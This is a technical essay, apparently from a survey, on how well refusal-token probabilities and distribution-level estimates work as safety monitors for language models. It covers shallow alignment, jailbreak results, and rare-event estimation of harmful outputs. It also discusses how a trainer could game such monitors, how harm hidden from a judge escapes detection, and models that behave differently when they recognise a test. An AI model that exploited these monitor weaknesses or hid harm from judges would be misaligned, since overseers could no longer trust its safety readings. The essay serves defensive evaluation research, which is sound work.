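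## Whether refusal probability can stay high while the answer is harmful

If a model gives a harmful answer despite a high refusal-token probability, the alarm has still worked, because it flagged the request. But an inspector who took the high probability as a sign of safety would be misled. A high probability should reassure an inspector only if harmful answers seldom follow it.

### From the opening to the whole answer

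A monitor can measure, at least roughly, how likely a model is to open with a refusal. If that probability is high, a harmful response is unlikely, provided that responses that open with a refusal contain no harm. Researchers have observed this regularity in many models, but it is not guaranteed. A model computes a new distribution at every position, so it could give "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 and then, two sentences later, give 0.99 to the first word of the instructions it has just declined to provide.

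Let r be the probability that a response has a refusal opening. Every response either has one or does not, so the probability of harm splits into two parts:

H = P(refusal opening and harm) + P(other opening and harm)

H = r·h_r + (1 − r)·h_c

Here h_r is the chance of harm after a refusal opening, h_c is the chance of harm after any other opening, and H is the prompt's harmful probability mass. The refusal-token probability is only an imperfect estimate of r, because "I" begins both "I cannot" and "I'd be happy to".

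We can infer very little about the overall probability of harm, H, from a high refusal probability, r, without some knowledge of h_r, the probability of harm after a refusal opening. Suppose r is 0.98 and h_c, the probability of harm after any other opening, is 0.686. If refusal openings never lead to harm, H is 0.02 × 0.686, or 1.4 per cent. If they lead to harm 16.4 per cent of the time, H is 0.98 × 0.164 + 0.02 × 0.686, or 17.4 per cent. The monitor reads 0.98 in both cases, although the risk is nearly thirteen times higher in the second.

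In this example, most of the harm comes from responses that begin with a refusal if h_r exceeds just 1.4 per cent. When h_r is 16.4 per cent, raising r from 0.98 to 0.999 only lowers H from 17.4 to 16.5 per cent.

### What follows a refusal opening

Both harm rates in the example are measurements. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to base models without safety training and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. They then supplied the first words of a refusal themselves and let the model continue:

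| Opening supplied | Harmful, Llama-2 7B base | Harmful, Gemma 7B base | H for Llama-2 if r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% | – |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% | 9.3% |

The figure in the first row approximates h_c and is probably slightly low, because it averages over every opening the model produced, including any refusals. The last column describes a hypothetical model that combines a base model's behavior with a well-trained model's opening.

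All five openings begin with the word "I", so a monitor that reads only the first token would give them the same score, although the rate of harmful answers that follow ranges from 2.1 to 16.4 per cent on Llama-2. Longer refusals are safer, presumably because an opening like "I apologize, but I cannot" is harder to continue into a harmful answer than "I apologize" alone.

The inspector's argument is much stronger for the safety-trained versions of the same two models. Neither produced a harmful response with any of the five openings. Zero out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of just under 1 per cent, but even at that rate H would be only about 2.3 per cent in the example. So for these two models, a high refusal probability was good evidence of a harmless answer when requests were plainly worded.

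### Why training can settle for the opening words

If a base model becomes this much safer after two or three words of refusal, safety training can achieve most of its effect by making those words likely. Qi and colleagues found signs that it works this way. On the same 330 instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7 per cent of its answers with "I am unable".

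They also measured where in a response the safety-trained model differs from the base model. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)), over all tokens v

where p is the safety-trained model's distribution and q is the base model's. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 at the first position, and the trained model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The divergence is 1.77. If at some later position the base model gives three tokens 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, and the trained model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is only 0.005, and the two models will behave almost identically from there.

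Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer and computed the divergence at every token of that answer. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This is the main evidence for shallow alignment. In the decomposition, safety training had raised r and left h_c close to its value in the base model. h_r is low in large part because the model had learned, before any safety training, that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

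They offer two reasons why training might stop there. In supervised training, the model imitates responses that people wrote, and nobody naturally writes a response that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so training has almost nothing to penalise. In the extreme case, the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0 and the rest of the answer, given that token, has probability 1. The whole answer then has probability 0, which satisfies the training objective.

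*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the push on each correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it gives a word deep inside the refusal a probability of 0.95, because the earlier words nearly determine it, the push is 0.05. The paper proves more generally that if every token beyond some position has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε) when training begins, where C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits.

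Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike. But Lyu and colleagues count a probability of around 0.5 as high in open-ended text, and at 0.5 the push from training is still half of its maximum. The theory therefore explains why training favours the opening words, but not, on its own, why training would leave the rest nearly unchanged.

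### Refusals that turn into answers

Shallow alignment mostly concerns h_c. The inspector's second premise fails when h_r is high, and the closest thing to a direct measurement of that comes from a defence paper. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, examined a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, after further training on harmful examples. They gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped them by the probability that the model would begin with a refusal:

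| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Began with a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

A monitor that accepted any response with a refusal probability of at least 0.9 would have passed 32 of these responses, and 22 of them were harmful. With so few requests, the true share of harmful responses could be anywhere from about half to four fifths, but that is far above the zero that Qi and colleagues found in the safety-trained Llama-2. The share fell as the refusal probability rose, but much too slowly for the monitor to be reliable, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

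Some of these responses may have been fairly mild. The judge in the paper scores each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of a harmful request), and scores of 3 or higher count as harmful. A 3 means that the model engaged with the request without clearly severe harm. Such partial compliance is common after an apology. For example, a model may decline to write a program and then describe in general terms how such programs work. Whether that counts towards h_r depends on where the judge sets the boundary for harm, so two inspectors could report quite different values for the same model.

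A response that opens with an apology may not be a refusal. While testing rival defences, Tian and colleagues found a damaged model that kept generating "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that", followed by "that" over and over. A monitor reading the first few tokens would have scored this as a firm refusal until the point where "not" was missing.

However, damage from further training often does show up in the refusal probability. In another experiment in the same paper, with different harmful training data and five models, the average probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, a drop any inspector would have noticed. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that harmful fine-tuning changes the distribution over the first few tokens the most.

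Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and in that case the warning signs seem fairly reliable. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on ordinary data such as general instructions or word problems. They applied a probe at the position where the model computes its first token. In the 84 versions that had become clearly more willing to answer harmful requests, the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 per cent of its original size, compared with 87 per cent in the rest. The more compliant a version had become, the smaller the gap. This evidence supports a refusal monitor only indirectly, because it comes from a probe, but it suggests that when nobody is trying to hide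 anything, the model's internal state just before it answers usually changes along with its behaviour.

In Tian and colleagues' paper, one kind of damage lowered the refusal probability nearly to zero. The other left it above 0.3 on every request, while most of the responses turned harmful. It is not clear what caused this difference, because both the training data and the test requests differed. The difference is important because a low refusal probability is informative, but an inspector who sees a high one cannot tell whether the model is sound or has the second kind of damage.

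### The first token and the answer in ordinary use

A language model's first-token probabilities can disagree with its written answer even when there is no attacker and the model is undamaged. Researchers who give models multiple-choice questions can compare the first-token probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", which takes less work than reading what the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the two methods agree, using 414 questions about public opinion with the options in ten different orders. For the chat versions of Llama-2, the first-token choice differed from the written answer 66.2 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 13.3 per cent in the largest.

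Refusals caused a good part of the disagreement. The smallest model declined to answer about half of the questions, but one of the answer letters always had the highest probability, so the first-token method recorded an opinion anyway. Other mismatches were unrelated to safety, and some arose because the model began with a pleasantry such as "Sure". On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest model's first token and written answer disagreed on 51.4 per cent of questions. The first-token method also understated the model's accuracy, giving 34.9 per cent compared with 41.0 per cent for its written answers.

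These figures are out of date, and they overstate the problem for a refusal monitor. An answer letter can be the most probable of the letters even when its probability is tiny and the model is about to write something else. The refusal-token probability is a share of the whole distribution, so when it is high, the model is about to write one of those tokens. But a refusal monitor also relies on a fixed list of tokens, and any such list works poorly when the model starts its responses in other ways.

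*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same problem, with mismatch rates from 10.2 to 56.8 per cent across four models. The highest rate was for a Gemma model that tended to begin with "Answer:", so its choice came at the third token. Reading that token instead made the result only slightly more stable. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) repeats the warning and suggests reading the probabilities after a fixed opening phrase.

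A first-token probability can also be extreme for reasons of style and carry little information about the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested how much the first token matters to Gemma 4 31B on school-level mathematics word problems. The chat version gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about three in ten million, yet it solved the problems almost equally well whichever of the twenty it had to start with. In the base version, where the probabilities were much more even, correctness fell from 70 to 55 per cent between the first choice and the twentieth. Later training had made the model far more certain about its first token, even though that token no longer mattered much. This result may not fully apply to refusals, because starting with "Sorry" restricts the rest of an answer more than starting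 with "Let" does.

### When the first token begins a thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Their first token is usually the start of that thought, such as "Okay" or "The", so the probability of "Sorry" at that position is a very weak sign of whether the model will refuse. A monitor could instead read the first token of the answer, but then it could no longer act before the model has written anything.

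The later reading also depends on the thought before it. Suppose nine thoughts in ten lead to a refusal probability of 0.99, and one in ten leads to 0.01. The true r is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.892, but no single reading would show that number. Nine times in ten, the inspector would see 0.99 and conclude that the model was safer than it is. Sampling many thoughts would fix this, but it would use most of the computation that the monitor was supposed to save.

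Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAVeR²* that a reasoning model may give harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. If users can see the reasoning, it is part of the response, and h_r has to include it. A monitor that reads the final answer will then correctly detect a genuine refusal but misjudge the harm in the response.

### Deliberate attempts

Nobody in these experiments was trying to keep the refusal probability high. Optimised prompts can draw harmful answers from safety-trained models, as Qi and colleagues discuss, but the usual ones would lower the refusal probability. Tian and colleagues' measurements show that fine-tuned models can keep a high refusal probability and still give harmful answers.

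There seems to be no published test of either against the kind of refusal-probability monitor a company might deploy, although one may exist. Tian and colleagues come closest, but they did not use harmless traffic to set a threshold. The training that damaged their model also took no account of any monitor, so their figure of 22 out of 32 arose by accident. Someone who trained a model to evade the monitor could presumably do at least as well, because the trainer controls both terms of the decomposition and the monitor measures only r.

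### Training that reaches past the opening

The natural response is to make safety training deeper, which has two separate aims. One is to make a response that opens with a refusal more likely to remain a refusal, which lowers h_r. The other is to make harmful content less likely after a different opening, which lowers h_c.

Qi and colleagues made an early attempt at the second. They trained the safety-trained Llama-2 further on 256 examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The KL divergence from the base model rose considerably at later positions, which shows that training changed the model there but not that it made the model safer. The drop in attack success rates is better evidence of safety. One type of attack fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, and other types fell further. The model's win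 rate against a reference model on general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) order training examples by difficulty, starting with those on which the model is already closest to the safe response before this training. They report that this extends safety alignment beyond the first few tokens and, compared with standard training on the same data, lowers the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points. Sun and colleagues (2026) reward a reasoning model separately for recognising a harmful request, for keeping harm out of both its reasoning and its answer, and for making the two consistent. When a safety update would make the model worse at reasoning, they remove the conflicting part of the update.

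Tian and colleagues address h_r. They wanted to let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without destroying its refusals, so they added a penalty during training for drifting away from them. They then tried protecting different parts of the refusal and averaged the share of harmful responses over five models and three sets of harmful coding requests:

| What the training protected | Harmful responses |
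|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| The first-token distribution | 71.9% |
| The first-token distribution and the first word of a refusal | 61.7% |
| A complete refusal of two sentences | 43.3% |
| The first-token distribution and the complete refusal | 23.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful responses 52.0 per cent of the time. Protecting the first token, the token a first-token monitor reads, left them with a considerably higher rate. Strengthening this protection did not reliably lower the rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 76.7 to 47.2 per cent at a medium setting, then rose to 92.4 per cent at the strongest.

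Tian and colleagues' result appears to conflict with an earlier one. Qi and colleagues also restrained the opening tokens during fine-tuning on harmful examples, and only 4.6 per cent of Llama-2's responses were harmful, against 88.9 per cent without the restraint. But they restrained the first five tokens strongly and the later ones weakly, using the customer's own examples. Tian and colleagues restrained only the first token, on eight fixed prompts, so the first-token distribution may well have drifted on other requests. Their result shows the danger of protecting too little of the response, but it does not cleanly measure how much harm can follow an intact first token.

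Deeper training also has drawbacks. *EOPSA* (2026) compares a model in training with a safer teacher, token by token. Tokens that bear on safety were 29.0 per cent of those examined but accounted for 48.3 per cent of the total divergence. The other 71 per cent mostly reflected style, and a model trained to copy the teacher at every position learns that style too and becomes worse at reasoning. The paper's method therefore trains only on selected tokens.

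A monitor that reads only the first token would largely miss the benefits of all these methods. Qi and colleagues' original Llama-2 and their retrained version would both open with a refusal to a blunt harmful request, so the monitor would probably score them about equally, although the retrained model is much harder to push into a harmful answer. A model could also lose this deeper training without any change in the monitor's reading.

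Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short stretch of text decides the rest, and train their model to state its decision explicitly. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", and only then its reply. The trained model diverges from the original throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe replies in five tests of long conversations rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent. The model also refused more harmless requests that look suspicious, with refusals rising from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent on one set and from 30.0 to 54.4 per cent on another.

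Every response from this model begins with the word "Assessment", so the refusal-token probability at the first position is useless. The natural replacement is the probability of "REFUSE" on the decision line. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "REFUSE", the reply was safe in every case, even before the additional training. So for this model, h_r is close to zero at the decision line on the conversations they tested. But those conversations followed fixed scripts, and Ma and colleagues leave opponents who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

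## Reading whole continuations instead of the first token

A first-token monitor misses harm that follows an apology. A monitor that read the probability of every continuation would catch it, because a harmful answer adds to the total probability of harmful answers whether it opens with "Sure" or "Sorry". Nobody can read every continuation, so researchers examine part of the distribution or estimate the total. Each of these methods could still miss some harm.

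### Why a small total would be reassuring

The strongest case for distribution-level monitoring is that the total probability of a prompt's harmful continuations determines how often the model answers it harmfully. If that total is one in a million, a million independent answers will contain one harmful answer on average, however the model usually phrases its refusals. This seems to leave little room for gaming. A trainer can make "Sorry" a more likely first token without making the model any safer, but can lower the true total probability of harmful continuations only by making harmful answers rarer.

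The argument needs four premises:

1. The sampler draws the text from the distribution that the monitor read.
2. The monitor counts every harmful continuation.
3. The judge, meaning the person or program that labels the continuations, recognises harm.
4. The prompt and weights in the test are the ones in use.

If some of these fail, the chance of a harmful answer can exceed the monitor's reading, but only by a limited amount:

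P(harm) ≤ C + U + M + D

Here C is the probability of the continuations that the monitor examined and the judge called harmful. U is the probability of the continuations that the monitor did not examine, and M is the probability of harmful continuations that the judge passed as safe. D is the distance between the distribution the monitor read and the one that produced the answer, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of continuations. Differences in the sampler, prompt or weights add to D.

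The monitor reports only C, so gaming it means lowering C while U, M or D stays large or grows. Suppose C is 0.2 per cent and the monitor left 7.7 per cent of the probability unexamined. Even with a perfect judge and no mismatch, the chance of harm could be as high as 7.9 per cent, about forty times C.

### The sampler can change the odds

A difference in temperature alone can make a monitor's estimate wrong. Suppose a harmful answer requires the model to pick an unlikely token three times, each with a probability of 0.01 against a single alternative at 0.99. At a temperature of 1, the answer has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. At a temperature of 1.5, each unlikely token has a probability of about 0.045, and the answer has a probability of about 89 in a million. A monitor that read the probabilities at a temperature of 1 would underestimate the risk almost ninetyfold for a user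 who had set the temperature to 1.5.

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. These tests cover only one answer per prompt, while a service that samples at random can produce others. An operator can avoid this problem by measuring with the service's own sampling settings, but that doesn't help if the host sends text that wasn't sampled from the model's distribution.

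### Counting with a bounded tree

Kapoor and colleagues estimate the harmful probability mass by examining a bounded tree of likely continuations. At each step they keep the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.99, with a maximum of two tokens. They repeat this from every branch for eight tokens, which gives at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations. Another language model labels each continuation as harmful or safe, and the reading is the total probability of the harmful ones. Discarded continuations count as unknown.

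If the kept tokens cover at least 99 per cent of the probability at every step, the tree covers at least 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent, after eight steps. This guarantee lapses whenever two tokens are not enough to reach 99 per cent, because the limit of two branches then takes over and the procedure keeps whatever those two happen to cover. The losses multiply:

| Probability kept at each step | Examined after eight steps | Unexamined |
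|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 0.90 | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.75 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

Coverage for a firm refusal probably stays near the top row, since the wording is almost fixed. Coverage will be lower when the model's probability is split between several openings, so it is likely to be poorest on the prompts where the reading matters most. Anyone who reports the harmful mass should therefore also report the unexamined mass.

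Even so, the tree shows differences that greedy decoding does not show. Kapoor and colleagues used such trees to measure the masses given earlier, 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, on 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench. A smaller Qwen2.5 model also had 0.004, and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.002. With greedy decoding, none of the four models gave a harmful answer to any request. A mass of 0.211 means that about one random sample in five would begin in a way the judge labels harmful.

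To check the readings, Kapoor and colleagues took 30 of the requests in 18 wordings each, sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 prompts, and had a different classifier count the harmful answers. They then measured the rank correlation between the two methods' orderings of the prompts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, and 0.72 and 0.73 for the Qwen models. Testers can use the readings to decide which prompts to look at first, but the correlations are too weak to certify that any one prompt is safe. The highest correlation was for Qwen2.5-7B, which also judged the tree, so that figure may be somewhat inflated.

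Eight tokens, or about six words, are enough for "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" but not for the guide itself, so the judge mostly rates openings. A response that apologises for two sentences and then complies would look safe throughout the tree. With a reasoning model, the tree would cover only the first words of the chain of thought. The tree covers more of the response than a first-token monitor does, but it would still miss much of the harm that shallow alignment fails to remove.

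### Following the margin through the answer

A monitor can look further ahead, and more cheaply, if it follows only the answer that the model is actually writing and reads the distribution at each step. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, call their version of this Temporal Logit Observability. It uses two fixed lists of English expressions, 21 that suggest compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and 26 that suggest refusal, such as "I cannot" and "illegal". At step t, the compliance–refusal margin is

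S(t) = (mean of the ten highest compliance logits) − (mean of the ten highest refusal logits)

If the compliance tokens have a mean of 14.2 and the refusal tokens a mean of 11.0, the margin is 3.2 and the model leans towards complying. A negative margin means the refusal tokens have the higher mean. The main score is the first step at which the margin falls below zero, because this tends to happen early in failed jailbreaks and late or never in successful ones.

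Park and colleagues tested four open-weight models against three kinds of jailbreak, using 60 harmful requests for each of the twelve combinations. They measured how well the timing score distinguished attacks that worked from those that failed. Over all 720 answers, it had an AUC of 0.784 (95 per cent interval 0.750 to 0.816), compared with 0.748 (0.715 to 0.780) for a simple search for refusal keywords. The two intervals overlap.

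Pooling also makes the timing score look better. When the AUC is calculated for each of the twelve combinations and then averaged, the timing score gets 0.679 and the keyword search gets 0.702. Part of the pooled lead therefore probably reflects differences between models and attacks, which do not help an operator who runs one model. For one attack on Qwen, every logit score had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.55, close to chance. The best result, 0.987 for the same attack on Llama, is based on only five successful attacks.

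The experiment supports reading past the first token. The average margin over the first five tokens had a pooled AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.680 for the margin before the first token. But a single threshold would not suit every model, because the average margin before the first token on harmful requests ranged from 0.62 for one combination to 11.97 for another.

Park and colleagues also used the score in a rule that stops an answer and substitutes a refusal if the margin has not gone below zero within five tokens. The rule reduced the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent. It helped against two of the three attacks but made no difference on any of the four models against the third, which spreads the request over several turns of conversation.

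The rule stopped no plain harmless requests. This is surprising, since a harmless answer has no obvious reason to lean towards refusal in its first five tokens. It may be that the lists contain common words once a tokenizer has split their phrases, which could push the margin below zero in ordinary text unrelated to refusal. The rule did stop 46.0 per cent of harmless requests that had the same format as an attack. A stricter version, which also required a warning sign before the first token, stopped 12.6 per cent of these.

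The method needs the full set of logits, or at least those of every token on the two lists, so the top-twenty lists that some vendors still return are not enough. Park and colleagues also exclude deliberate manipulation of the logits from their threat model, so their results do not show how hard the margin is to game. A trainer would have to shift the logits of two short lists at several positions instead of one. This is more work than fooling a first-token monitor, but the trainer could set the rest of the distribution just as freely.

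### The probability of one sentence

Another shortcut is to choose a continuation in advance and compute its exact probability. Aranguri, a researcher at Goodfire, did this in 2026 to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. This matters for safety tests because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use.

The monitor inserts the sentence "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary in the model's chain of thought. It then multiplies the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's successive tokens. If those were 0.2, 0.3, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.01, the sentence would have a probability of six in a million. Sampling continuations from that point would take about 170,000 tries to produce the sentence once, but the monitor computes its probability in a single pass through the model.

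Aranguri tried the monitor on Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot, using one set of prompts from a safety test and another from real conversations. Given one sampled response per prompt, the monitor separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.79. The usual method, in which another model counts how many responses mention a test, reached only 0.75 with 100 responses per prompt. The monitor scored 0.74 before Kimi had written any reasoning.

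The safety-test prompts concern national security and public safety, so the monitor might partly have detected their subject. Comparing prompts within the safety test avoids this problem. The monitor predicted which of these prompts would lead Kimi to mention a test at least once in 100 responses, and it did better with one response than the usual method did with ten. Whether the prompt ever led to such a mention explained 24.9 per cent of the variation in the monitor's score, while whether the particular response mentioned a test explained only 0.4 per cent. Kimi's awareness of being tested therefore seems to depend largely on the prompt, and a single response often fails to show it.

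The monitor measures the probability of only one sentence, a very small part of the distribution. That sentence opens just 13.3 per cent of the sentences that the other model flagged as signs of awareness, and the rest could still be likely when its probability is low. The monitor works only if the model tends to make that sentence more likely when it recognises a test. A commenter on Aranguri's post asked about models that behave differently under test but never say so, and the sentence might be a weak signal for these. Aranguri notes that activation probes could detect awareness whether or not the model tends to express it. Training that happened to discourage this one phrase would also lower the reading without changing what the model recognises.

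### One in a million

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. An inspector who samples 10,000 answers has a 99 per cent chance of seeing none. A service that answers 100 million such queries will produce about 100. The inspector's clean result is correct, but it rules out much less than it seems to:

| Samples, none harmful | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Harmful answers that rate would give in 100 million queries |
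|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

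Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single greedy answer conceals. They put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models, then sampled 10,000 answers to each question:

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
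| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute and is still too few to measure a rate of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They alter the model so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, and each of these is 10,000 times less likely under the original. Then 1,000 samples will contain about ten harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million, the rate under the original model.

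This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But Angell and colleagues could check it only on questions for which ordinary sampling had found some harm. Some of their estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion for one question, and have not been confirmed directly. The altered model may also rarely produce some kind of harmful answer that the original can give. A few hundred samples could then miss it, and the estimate would be too low with nothing to reveal the error.

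Liu and colleagues start many answers at once from the unaltered model. At intervals they pause, copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading for harm, and drop some of the others. They weight each answer so that the copying does not bias the estimated probability of harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious and together carry 1 per cent of the weight. If the method turns them into 500 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002, and five copies that end in harm add up to an estimate of one in 10,000. Poor choices of which answers to copy make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

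For one prompt that occasionally led a small story-writing model to produce a toxic story, the best version's average estimate was 1.25 in 100,000, within 1 per cent of the reference value. But the reference came from about a million ordinary samples, only 13 or so of them toxic, so chance alone could move it by a quarter. Individual runs of the method also varied by more than the size of the estimate, and it was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, the published comparisons cover harm rates between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent, thousands of times higher than one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) borrows another technique from physics, which repeatedly edits one completion and accepts or rejects each change.

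Researchers have checked much smaller probabilities only in much smaller models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the related problem of estimating how often a model that always picks its top token will pick one particular token when its input is random. Their models had at most four layers, so they could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling is almost useless here because it nearly always returns zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

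Importance sampling worked best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, so it can fail when those inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, which does not require finding one. One method splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It relies on the two parts being independent, which may not be true. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

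An estimate can be wrong in either direction, and for a safety monitor an underestimate is usually worse. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so the earlier study used the known answers to adjust its estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those answers in practice. They propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is. They also introduce an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as six steps of one in ten make one in a million. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, their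 estimator beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

### What the judge gets wrong

All these totals depend on a judge, and the judge's mistakes matter more when harm is rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If the true rate of harm is one in a million, the measured rate will be about 101 in a million, and 99 per cent of the flagged answers will be harmless. Given 10,000 harmless answers, the same judge would flag at least one 63 per cent of the time. Some of the large increases that Angell and colleagues report could therefore be judging errors. However, the low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that their judge raised false alarms less often than one in 10,000, at least on that model's answers.

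Missed harm is the more serious problem when someone is trying to game the monitor. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers at random, the estimate is a fifth too low, which hardly matters when the rates being compared differ by factors of a thousand. But if a model puts harmful content in a form the judge never recognises, such as a message hidden in ordinary-looking text, the estimate can be zero even when the true probability of harmful output is high. More samples would not help, because the judge would miss the harm in those too. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

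The definition of harm can also change after the test. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, then reused their existing samples. Two methods that had concentrated their samples on stories that met the original definition underestimated the new rate by about 60 per cent. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2 per cent, because their samples still represented the original model's whole distribution.

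### Other prompts, other weights

A precise reading for one prompt can be almost no guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question, Phi-4's estimated harmful mass was 5 in a trillion in the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand in the worst rewording. For another, Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent. Testing only the original wordings would have made both models look extremely safe on these questions.

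A live monitor could avoid this mismatch by reading the prompt the user sent, but the amount of computation is a serious obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues' tree can require 255 next-token distributions and 256 judgements for each prompt, and importance sampling requires hundreds of complete answers. These methods are therefore more practical for testing a model before release, when the inspector has to guess which prompts users will send. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses part of this problem by ranking the prompts that have shown no failure so far, to decide which deserve more samples. The ranking uses their early results and what they have in common with other prompts.

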